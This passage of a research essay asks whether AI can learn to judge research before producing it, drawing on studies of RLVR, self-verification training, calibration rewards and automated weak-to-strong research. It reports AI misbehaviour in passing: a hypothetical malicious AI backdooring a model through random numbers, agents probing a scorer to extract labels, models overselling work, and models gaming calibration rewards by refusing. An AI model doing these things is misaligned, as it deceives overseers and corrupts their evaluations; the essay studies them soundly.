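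The best reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to accept work that is hard to check. If she asks for a program that stops and gets one that nobody can follow, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

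Sending work back doesn't help a reviewer much against an author who wants to deceive her, because he can hide a flaw in work that looks simple. Leike accepts that this makes evaluation much harder. In his example, a malicious AI writes training code that plants a hidden weakness in the resulting model by controlling only the random numbers. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the code. Leike also points out that superhuman Go programs still lose to simple exploits.

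Even then, a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. A security hole can take months to discover, but a programmer can usually confirm it soon after someone points it out. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to confirm what it found. But confirming and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. In the vaccination paper, a critic might point out the Saturday opening, and the authors might drop the Saturday appointments. The two clinics' patients would still differ, and the referee would be no closer to knowing whether anything else was wrong. Some flaws may also be so subtle that people reject a correct explanation of them. Nobody would record those as flaws, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare.

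Training a model to win a reviewer's approval also rewards work that exploits her blind spots, even without any intent to deceive, which is how Wentworth expects slop to arise. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would persuade a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A persuasive text picked at random would almost certainly be wrong, and picking more persuasive ones wouldn't necessarily help. Human researchers' papers come from the same set but are right far more often, because the researchers were trying to find out what was true. A model that imitates those researchers may keep some of this advantage, but training it on approval may remove it.

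The length of the review also matters. In a short review, fooling the reviewer is probably easier than doing good research. If well-informed critics spend weeks attacking a proposal, doing the research properly may become the easier way to pass. But weeks of criticism take a lot of work, and reviewing looked attractive partly because it required little.

### Judging one's own attempts

A model working on a long problem makes many choices before any reward arrives. It picks an approach, decides whether an intermediate result looks right, and sometimes gives up and starts again. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, with one good and one bad option at each. A model that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, while a model that recognizes the good option 90% of the time succeeds about once in eight. So even if the reward depends only on the final answer, training should also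 improve the model's judgment of the intermediate steps.

On this view, such an internal evaluator explains why RLVR has worked better on long problems than some people expected. As tasks get longer, the reward comes later and carries less information about each choice, which should have slowed progress sharply. Yet in DeepSeek's experiment, with a single rule-based reward, the model's responses grew from a few hundred tokens to around ten thousand while its accuracy rose. That makes more sense if the model had learned to estimate for itself how an attempt was going than if it had only the external reward to guide it.

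AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess and Go, uses one component to score positions and a search procedure written by its programmers to choose moves. Training improves the scores but can't change the search. A language model has no separate scoring component or fixed search. It explores by writing out its reasoning, and as it does so it has to work out which lines look promising and in what terms to think about them. Because training can improve all of this, the external reward only has to keep the model's own judgment roughly accurate, much as people acquire scientific judgment from noisy and incomplete feedback.

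Models still lag in research taste, which here means judging whether a long and uncertain project is worth pursuing. The usual explanation is that nobody has a reliable reward for taste. People who believe in the internal evaluator instead attribute the lag to the fact that models seldom choose their own projects. Training improves only the abilities a model uses in rewarded attempts, and a model that always works on assigned problems never practices choosing one. Similarly, a child learns more about which questions are worth asking by designing her own science project than by carrying out somebody else's design.

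A classic experiment by Held and Hein offers another analogy. They raised kittens in pairs. One walked around a chamber while the other rode in a small gondola that gave it the same view. Only the walking kitten learned to coordinate its movements with what it saw. The passenger didn't put out its paws when someone lowered it toward a surface, and it didn't avoid visible drops. A language model in pretraining is like the passenger, because it predicts text that other people chose. It makes its own choices only in later training, when it may be hard to change deeply. The proposed remedy is to let models direct their own learning as early as possible.

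The main weakness of letting models choose their own projects is that they would have the same problem as the funding committee. Results come late, and rejected projects never produce any. People who favour this remedy accept that the value of a new idea often becomes clear only in hindsight, and that keeping a model's abstract ideas accurate without an outside check is a severe technical problem. So giving models more freedom to choose can't replace the missing reward.

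What the internal evaluator learns to recognize also depends on the reward. If the reward comes from unit tests, the model learns to tell whether code will pass them, even by cheating. This skill should help a reviewer find false steps and wrong numbers, but there is less reason to expect it to help her decide whether a result matters. Results from kittens are also weak evidence about language models. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same rewards and let only one of them choose its tasks.

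### Working from text and records

The vaccination study took two clinics, 400 patients and a month, but a referee can review it from her desk. In chemistry or biology, an AI author needs laboratory equipment, people or robots to operate it, and time for the experiments to run, while an AI reviewer needs only the manuscript and perhaps the data. AI could therefore learn to review papers in those fields before it can produce them, even if a model were equally good at both. Leike expects language models to overtake people at tasks whose inputs and outputs are all text of limited length, which describes much of a referee's work.

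Research also leaves records of how earlier judgments turned out. Some conferences publish their referees' reports, journals publish notices when they retract papers, and replication teams repeat old experiments to check the results. A developer could use replications as an answer key by showing a model the original paper, asking whether the result will replicate, and rewarding a correct prediction. This would give the model some of the feedback it lacks when it only reads other people's opinions of a paper.

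The most serious objection is that reading a paper often isn't enough to tell whether its claims are true. Leike notes that the market for nutritional supplements is full of poor products because buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out what is in them. A referee with a table of laboratory measurements is in a similar position. If the staff at Clinic A had invented plausible attendance figures, she might find no trace of it in the paper. Leike also doubts that reviewing code is always easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it. If the code might contain a deliberate trap, rewriting it from scratch could be easier. Not needing a laboratory is therefore an advantage mainly for reviews that don't depend on what a laboratory would find.

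There are also few replication records compared with the number of questions RLVR uses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning, used 32 questions per step, so a collection of 320 replications would last 10 of its 10,400 steps before repeating. Pretraining data may include the outcomes of older replications, in which case a model could predict them correctly from memory rather than by judgment.

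Retractions are more misleading, because a paper that hasn't been retracted isn't necessarily sound. Suppose 200 papers in 1,000 are unsound, and journals retract 10 of those and no sound ones. A developer who treats the other 990 as sound will mislabel 190 unsound papers, so J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is only 0.05. The errors won't be random either. Journals can retract only papers whose problems somebody has noticed, so a model trained on these labels might learn to spot duplicated images and miss faulty reasoning. Published reviews are no better as labels, since they record only what referees thought.

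### Paying for good judges

AI companies want systems that can do valuable research, and automatic checks alone will not be enough to build them. This applies to research that makes AI more capable as well as to AI safety research. Someone has to decide which score to raise, and a higher score can be misleading. Researchers can train on the test questions by accident, fit a method too closely to one dataset, or choose a benchmark that makes the method look better than it is. A company that wants more than a better coding assistant therefore needs judgment about research, and so do companies in medicine and other sciences.

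The same difficulty appears in most fields because research has two kinds of impact, and both take time to appear. A paper has scientific impact when it makes other good research possible, and practical impact when it changes something outside research. String theory may have had great scientific impact and no practical impact, while a trial of a well-understood drug may have the reverse. Experienced researchers can guess at either kind, but the only dependable way to find out is to wait. Safety research has an extra difficulty, because nobody can yet test whether a method will make a far more capable AI system safe. Other researchers can still judge whether a safety paper is technically correct and whether it opens up new work, as they do in other fields.

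A company training AI to do research can't delay each model update until a drug has finished its clinical trials, or until the next large training run shows whether a new technique helped. If it rewards papers that look good to human judges, it is likely to get papers that look good whether or not the research is sound. If it trains only on narrow, quickly scored tasks, people will still have to choose the questions, and the company will miss much of the commercial value of automated research. Companies therefore have a strong reason to find a fast, reliable way to judge research, and a method developed for profitable research might also work for safety research.

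Such a solution wouldn't need a perfect score for papers. Developers could try to train habits that improve research, such as checking one's work, considering other explanations and making predictions before seeing the results, and hope that these carry over to questions nobody can score. Human researchers acquire judgment without writing hundreds of papers and waiting to see how each one turns out, so it must be possible to learn it from much less feedback.

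Demand doesn't guarantee supply, however, as Leike's comparison with supplements illustrates. Plenty of people would pay for a supplement that works, but the market is full of bad ones because buyers can't tell the difference. An AI company shopping for a judge of research has the same problem. To know whether the judge is any good, the company has to compare its verdicts with the truth, which the company doesn't have. The reported spending on training environments shows that companies will pay for checks that work, but not that they can buy a reliable check for importance.

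Companies might also decide that they don't need a good AI judge, because automatic checks may keep producing profitable improvements for years while people supply the missing judgment. Commercial pressure makes progress on reviewing more likely, but it doesn't determine when that progress will come. Even if the pressure is strong, simple training on narrow scores might lead to dangerously capable AI before anyone has built a good judge.

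### What each argument predicts

If recognizing good work is generally easier than producing it, a reviewer should be able to assess work by a more capable author. Researchers could test this by having a weaker model review papers or proofs written by a stronger one. The weaker model's advantage should shrink when developers train the stronger model to win its approval, and the important question is whether any of that advantage remains. The other three arguments could hold even if the weaker model failed this test.

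If the internal-evaluator argument is right, training on outcomes should improve a model's judgment even if it never sees a review. A model free to choose its projects should also develop better taste than one that receives the same rewards for assigned work. If skill comes mainly from records, neither kind of training should matter as much as the number of recorded outcomes in a field. An AI reviewer might then do better in psychology, which has many replications, than in a branch of mathematics where few referees' reports are public. The internal-evaluator argument implies the opposite, since mathematics is where models have had the most practice judging their own attempts.

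The argument from demand predicts that AI will learn to judge work first where that judgment has the most commercial value. It should learn which drug candidate deserves a trial before it learns which historical question deserves a book, and spending on judges should rise when cheaper checks stop producing gains. The argument is therefore hard to refute with current evidence. If models review badly today, that counts against the claim that reviewing is naturally easier, but it may only mean that companies haven't yet needed to pay for better reviewing.

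## The case that the real divide is between checkable and uncheckable work

For a language model in training, proving a theorem may have more in common with finding a mistake in someone else's proof than with deciding which theorem to prove. A program can often score the first two tasks, but it may take years to learn whether the choice of theorem was a good one. On this view, producing and reviewing research each include work that someone can check quickly and work that nobody can, and AI will become good at the checkable work in both before it becomes good at the uncheckable work in either.

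| | Checkable | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Producing** | Proving a stated theorem | Choosing which theorem to try |
| **Reviewing** | Finding a counterexample to a published claim | Judging whether a result matters |

Suppose a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for the first 40 values, but a reviewer who tries n = 40 gets 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, so a program could reward a model for finding the error. The author might then look for a formula that lasts longer, or ask whether any formula built this way from powers of n can give only primes. None can, and the proof takes a few lines that Lean could check. But no program could check the author's decision to ask that question or the reviewer's decision about whether the answer deserves publication.

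Tests of AI in mathematics mostly cover proving. *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research-level questions with encrypted answers, tests only what it calls the "final and most well-specified stage" of research. It points out that Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture depended on earlier work by Thurston, who found a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Hamilton, who found a way to describe how they change. According to Nature, ten researchers each supplied a question they had already solved and that appeared nowhere in print or online. This kept models from recalling the answers. It also means a mathematician had already found each question worth asking and knew it had an answer.

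Tasks in the checkable column also involve some judgment. METR found that code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results, even though the task looks well defined. The two columns are therefore the ends of a range, and most real tasks fall between them.

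### How people evaluate different kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a figure improved, such as a model's score at predicting text. In normal science, such as biology and physics, they ask vaguer questions about whether an experiment was well conducted and what its results mean, but further experiments keep correcting their answers. He includes mathematics here because people have a good record of checking proofs, even without a computer. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

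This classification doesn't depend on how much original thinking the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He does count a forecast about the year 2050, even though it will eventually turn out right or wrong, because nobody can look up the answer when judging it.

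Carlsmith's evidence is the track record of human research. Experts in the experimental sciences have made a lot of progress that they agree on, while philosophers still disagree about basic questions. Within science, he thinks neuroscience and economics have a harder time because neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

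This is good evidence about people, but it may not carry over to language models. Carlsmith finds leading AI systems decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. He also notes that conceptual work might be easier to automate in one respect, because nobody has to wait for experiments to finish. His distinction shows where errors are likely to go unnoticed, but it doesn't follow that AI must be worse at uncheckable work.

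### Using checkable research to improve the rest

Carlsmith hopes that progress on experimental research will help with conceptual research. If AI could do experimental alignment research as well as top human experts, labs could run many experiments to find better ways of evaluating ideas that no experiment can test. They could, for example, keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Both experiments would let researchers test a method of judging before relying on it for questions with no known answer.

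Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried something like the first stage of this plan. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker, less accurate one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

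If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 80% with correct labels, and a new method reaches 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

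The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the improvement may come from selecting whatever happened to do well on that test. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. The best method transferred to new datasets in mathematics and coding. But when the researchers tried another leading method on a production model, the gain was half a point, which is within noise, although they suspect their own setup was partly responsible. Anthropic reported a stronger result in August 2026, when automated researchers found a way to reduce measurable faults in a model's behaviour that beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

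In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the problem and how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, because agents that chose their own soon settled on a few kinds of idea and made slower progress. But the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which led Wen and colleagues to wonder whether research needs good taste or just enough variety. Variety can replace taste only if each attempt gets a quick, trustworthy score. The researchers now see designing such scores, a task that is itself hard to check, as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

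These experiments don't show that the second stage of Carlsmith's plan would work. In one possible failure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If those tests measure honesty badly, the model only learns to predict the results of bad tests. Dividing a hard judgment into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier. Someone still has to decide, for instance, how much an experiment on a deliberately altered model reveals about an ordinary one.

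### Experiments that already depend on judgment

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science can't get far without conceptual judgment. One gave the example of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, which some sources put at about 1 millisecond and others at about 10. Repeating both experiments would probably produce the same two numbers, and a scientist might conclude that the answer depends on the method. The reader suspects the simpler explanation that the 1-millisecond figure measures how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, mostly by drifting away, and that people who quote it mistake this for reabsorption.

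A scientist can notice this only by asking what the experiment measures. A model rewarded whenever a result replicated would gain nothing by checking this, since the 1-millisecond result does replicate. If such cases are common in science, training on experimental feedback alone won't produce a good experimental scientist, unless the model also happens to pick up conceptual judgment. Progress on checkable work, which was supposed to help develop that judgment, would then slow for lack of it.

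Carlsmith's definition answers part of the objection. Once somebody suggests that the chemical is drifting away, an experiment can test the suggestion, so the work counts as checkable however much insight it took. But if a reviewer asks a model whether a paper contains any confusion of this kind and the model finds none, there is no specific claim to test. The model may have missed something, or it may be telling the author what he wants to hear. A single review can therefore include both checkable work, in its specific criticisms, and uncheckable work, in its verdict that nothing else is wrong.

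### Tasks that only look uncheckable

A task can also seem uncheckable because nobody has yet made an attempt good enough to grade. One researcher had 12 models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each make three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate between AI systems. In that experiment, two players take turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and a simple image classifier picks the winner after seeing only six pixels.

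The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that the attempts met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the earlier models left placeholders in place of the difficult code. Later ones made subtler mistakes, such as omitting a minus sign, which turned the liar into the other player's partner. When the attempts were graded only as pass or fail, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, because almost all of them failed until GPT-5, when most began to succeed.

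In 2023 this would have looked like a poor task for RLVR, because every attempt would have failed. Even with partial credit, the attempts would have scored nearly the same. The same may be true of some research tasks today. Even if experts reject every research idea a model proposes, the ideas may still be improving from one model to the next.

It is unclear how far this applies to research judgment. The example was a single programming task whose correct version had been public for years, so the researcher could write down what success required. Nobody can write 14 requirements for deciding whether a theorem matters and expect other experts to accept them. Better attempts will make some apparently uncheckable tasks easier to grade, but a reviewer's verdict on importance may remain hard to grade however well she argues for it.

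The effects of difficulty can also be mistaken for the effects of a lack of checks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's experience, that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems mostly on larger, harder tasks. These tasks also tend to be harder to check. A model that does worse at them may be struggling with their size, so a fair test of the checkability view would compare tasks of similar difficulty.

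### Whether production still comes first

If checkability is what matters, a model trained to find planted errors should improve about as fast as one trained to prove theorems, while choosing problems and judging importance should lag behind together. If reviewing comes first because recognizing good work is easier than making it, models should be better at reviewing than at producing in both columns of the table. If production comes first, models should lag at reviewing overall, though the reasoning behind that view implies an exception for errors that a program can score. AI searches for errors in mathematics papers provide evidence about checkable reviewing, and case studies of AI doing open-ended research provide evidence about uncheckable production.

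That exception makes it hard to treat checkability as a refutation of the production-first argument, which relied on the same premise. An example with invented numbers shows how both can predict the same result. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year on checkable work and 2 on the rest, and that 60% of producing is checkable but only 25% of reviewing. On average, producing improves by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points a year and reviewing by 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. With these rates of gain, producing improves faster whenever a larger share of it is checkable. Its share is probably larger, because automatic checks cover only some of a reviewer's error-finding and literature search.

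Averages can mislead, though, because a job may need all of its parts. A flawless proof of a pointless theorem contributes little, and a reviewer who catches every wrong number but can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim isn't reliable. If producing and reviewing research both require the same judgment that AI lacks, AI could become capable of both at about the same time.

People can supply some of that judgment in the meantime, and this takes much less of their time for production than for review. One person can choose a problem and a score, then leave a team of agents to work on it for hundreds of hours, as Wen and colleagues did, while a reviewer has to judge each new result. If "producing research" means getting from a given problem to an acceptable result, people have already done the part that is hardest to check, and production has a clear advantage. Wen and colleagues did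 find that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. But they had a score to help them, and they expect agents that optimize only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify.

A weaker version of the production-first argument still holds. AI may well produce large amounts of research on human-chosen problems before it can review that research reliably, but this is no reason to expect every part of reviewing to lag. Developers could train models now to find counterexamples and false steps, without first working out how to judge importance.

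## Whether training a model to produce improves or harms its judgment

The production-first argument depends on the assumption that a model can practise solving problems without becoming a much better judge of solutions. Experiments on small models partly support this. On average, training them to solve maths problems barely changed their ability to recognize right answers, although the largest model improved. Training them to recognize right answers improved that ability more at every size, and also made them better at solving problems.

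Some people go further and claim that RLVR damages judgment by teaching a model to guess when it should admit ignorance and by narrowing the range of ideas it produces. The evidence about guessing is fairly good, but researchers still dispute the narrowing. Nearly all the evidence on both claims comes from questions with known answers, so it applies much more to a reviewer's ability to find errors than to her sense of what matters.

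### Learning to solve and learning to judge

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same model, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One copy of each version learned to solve problems and earned the usual reward when its final answer matched the key. The other copy learned to judge its own answers. It answered a batch of problems, a program marked the answers, and the model then saw a problem with one of its answers and had to decide whether the answer was right. It earned a reward only when its verdict agreed with the program's, not for solving the problem. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on the same maths problems, using the GRPO method.

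Half of the answers in each judging batch were right and half were wrong, so a model couldn't earn most of the reward by approving everything.

Afterwards the researchers tested every copy on solutions written by a different model. The table shows how often each gave the correct verdict.

| Model size | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
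| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judgment, worsened the middle one's and improved the largest one's, for an average change of almost exactly zero. But the largest model's judgment improved by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 points when it trained on judging directly, so learning to solve problems gave it most of the same benefit. The benefit might also be strong in the far larger models that companies sell if it grows with model size, but three models are too few to show whether it does.

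None of these judges is very good. Random guessing would score 50%, and the smallest model started below that. If 70% of the solutions in the test were correct, a judge that accepted every solution would beat all nine scores in the table.

A second test is closer to reviewing. The researchers took partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, used another model to insert mistakes, and asked each copy to continue from there. To reach the right answer, a copy had to notice a mistake without being told about it. The copy trained to judge did much better than the untrained model, while the copy trained to solve did only marginally better.

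This makes DeepSeek-R1's habit of going back over its own steps seem weaker evidence that training a model to produce answers teaches it to check them. Chen and colleagues cite later analyses suggesting that, in much of this behaviour, the model appears to check a step but the check has little effect on the final answer. Their own results point the same way. They had the smallest model attempt each problem 32 times, then compared a plain vote among its answers with a vote weighted by its own verdicts. On a standard set of 500 problems, weighting lowered the score of the copy trained to solve from 54.2% to 53.0% and raised that of the copy trained to judge from 55.2% to 56.4%, though each change amounts to only six problems.

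Copies trained only to judge answers solved maths problems about as well as copies trained to solve them. Across six sets of problems, the judging copies averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from the smallest model to the largest, while the solving copies averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest judging copy also wrote about a quarter as much text per problem as the largest solving copy. Training to judge probably helped because the easiest way to check an answer to a competition problem is to work the problem again, which gives the model a lot of practice at solving. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's average to 40.3%.

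In the experiment, learning to judge required the same answer key as learning to solve. This fits the view that RLVR's effect depends on whether answers can be checked, rather than on whether the model is producing or judging. RLVR improved whichever skill the developers used the key to reward, and in practice it has favoured production partly because developers have mostly rewarded production.

These exercises are very different from research papers. A competition problem takes a few lines and has one right answer, and the judge only has to say yes or no. This training might help a model notice the wrong percentage in the vaccination paper's title, but it offers no practice at noticing that the Saturday opening could explain the result. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models or to subjects outside mathematics.

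### Judging work that a model can't produce

A model can learn to check solutions without being able to find one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid, to score the valid one higher. On new networks it chose correctly 99.3% of the time. When asked to write a valid route, it never succeeded, even on the networks it had trained on.

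This is possible because of how the model scored a route:

score = β × ln(probability of the route now / probability of the route before training)

β is a fixed positive number, so the score depends only on how much the probability has changed. Suppose training raises the model's chance of writing a particular correct route from one in a trillion to three in a trillion. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so this route now scores well above a wrong one whose probability hasn't changed, even though the model will still never write it in practice.

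The result seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, whose models became better at solving problems by learning to judge solutions. The task may explain the difference, since checking a Hamiltonian cycle only requires following the connections one at a time, which gives no practice at finding a route. Whether learning to judge helps a model produce probably depends on whether judging requires it to redo the work. The training also differed, since Razin and colleagues used labelled pairs instead of RLVR. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to judge solutions without being able to produce them, so AI reviewers could be better than AI authors, but it doesn't show whether RLVR favours producing or judging.

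The gap between checking and producing can also change during training. When Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, the models were at first better at recognizing the facts than at stating them, but this gap usually disappeared with enough repetition. When they then trained the same models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined slowly and settled at a higher level. This is the opposite of what we would expect if further training mainly harmed judgment, but none of this training used verifiable rewards.

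In their last experiment, which had a less comforting result, they replaced each fact with a new version. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer was false, and the same is true of much scientific writing. A model might be trained on the vaccination paper in one round and on a large trial that found no effect in the next. It could then describe the trial accurately and still approve a proposal that relies on the original result.

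### Why guessing pays

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an August 2026 essay by Inspecting Intelligence, claims that RLVR damages judgment. It suggests that the training could make a model's ideas less varied, discourage it from admitting uncertainty, and make its writing worse in ways that are hard to notice. The author thinks the decline in writing matters least, because a formulaic essay can still contain sound reasoning.

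The concern about uncertainty follows from the reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, guessing earns p on average. Guessing therefore earns more than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 1%.

A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs c and "I don't know" still earns 0, the average reward for guessing is

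p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and 9 raises it to 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two systems that train models this way. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties. The thresholds are exact only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right, and a real model may not.

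The penalty works only if admitting ignorance scores better than being wrong, which is why DAPO's −1 for every failure had no such effect. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right (reward 1), gets 4 wrong (−1) and says "I don't know" in 2 (0). The average reward is −0.25, so admitting ignorance scores above average and the update makes it more likely. If the model gets 6 right, gets 1 wrong and admits ignorance once, the average is about 0.63, and the update makes admitting ignorance less likely. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to say "I don't know" on problems it gets wrong more often than right.

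For a reviewer, "the evidence doesn't settle this" is often the correct verdict, as it would be for the vaccination paper. Inspecting Intelligence distinguishes confident wrong answers to questions that have answers from settled-sounding answers to questions nobody has resolved, but it has evidence only for the first kind. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But the two models may differ in many ways besides the amount of RLVR, so these figures can't show that RLVR was the cause.

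### Rewarding honest confidence

Experiments that change only the reward are better evidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. One version received ordinary RLVR. The other also stated a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward was

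(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a reward of 0.99 for a right answer with 90% confidence and −0.81 for a wrong answer with the same confidence. Lowering the confidence in the wrong answer to 10% raises its reward to −0.01.

The next table gives two measures of how well the models judged their own answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 80% confident in each of its answers but gets only 60% of them right has an error of 0.20. Separation is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and a model that can't tell them apart scores 0.50.

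| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of question used in training** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets of questions** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR improved calibration on the questions it trained on, probably because the model got more of them right rather than because it got better at telling which answers were right. Calibration worsened on other questions. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. With 63.0% accuracy on the training questions, that error would be 0.37, exactly what the RLVR model scored. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the other questions, which also matches. The model's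 separation score of 0.50 confirms that its stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right.

The RLVR model still had some signal of which answers were right, even though its stated confidence didn't reflect it. Damani and colleagues found that the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer gave a separation of 0.72 on the training questions, better than any model's stated confidence. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the word probabilities gave only 0.52, but a separate classifier trained on the RLVR model's solutions reached 0.78. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before answering helped very little, lowering its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

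RLCR barely reduced accuracy, but the exact form of the reward matters. Suppose the best answer a model can find has a 50% chance of being right, and the model reports 50% confidence. Its average reward under RLCR is 0.25, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets 0. If the squared penalty is replaced with a logarithmic one, another standard way to score forecasts, the average reward for the honest attempt drops to about −0.19. The deliberately wrong answer still gets 0, so the model does better by choosing it.

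Models do exploit such rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports training two other small models under a range of reward schemes. Under some schemes, the models declined to answer, which reliably counted as wrong, and collected the reward for predicting that they would be wrong. Someone reading only the answers could have mistaken these refusals for honesty. Scaling down the logarithmic penalty removed the incentive, and the behaviour didn't appear.

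These results support a limited version of the damage claim. Ordinary RLVR does not reward expressions of doubt, and this model expressed none. Changing the reward largely fixed the problem on familiar questions and reduced it on others. However, an error of 0.21 is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. As with learning to judge, the fix needed an answer key, so training can reward a confidence of 70% that a paper's central claim is true only after someone finds out whether it is.

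### Whether RLVR narrows what a model can solve

RLVR might also harm judgment by making a model less inventive, and so worse at thinking of other explanations for a paper's results. The experiments on this count how many problems a model solves given many attempts at each, and don't measure reviewing.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RLVR version did.

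An invented example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

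Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set. The original model had reached the right answer to 25 of these problems, and for 24 of those 25 it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't give it new ones. Training a model on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did expand the range of problems it could solve.

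*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly found that, across the benchmarks, the problems models could no longer solve after RLVR outnumbered the ones they had become able to solve. One reason may be that a model trained with RLVR learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where a model most needs a new way of reasoning.

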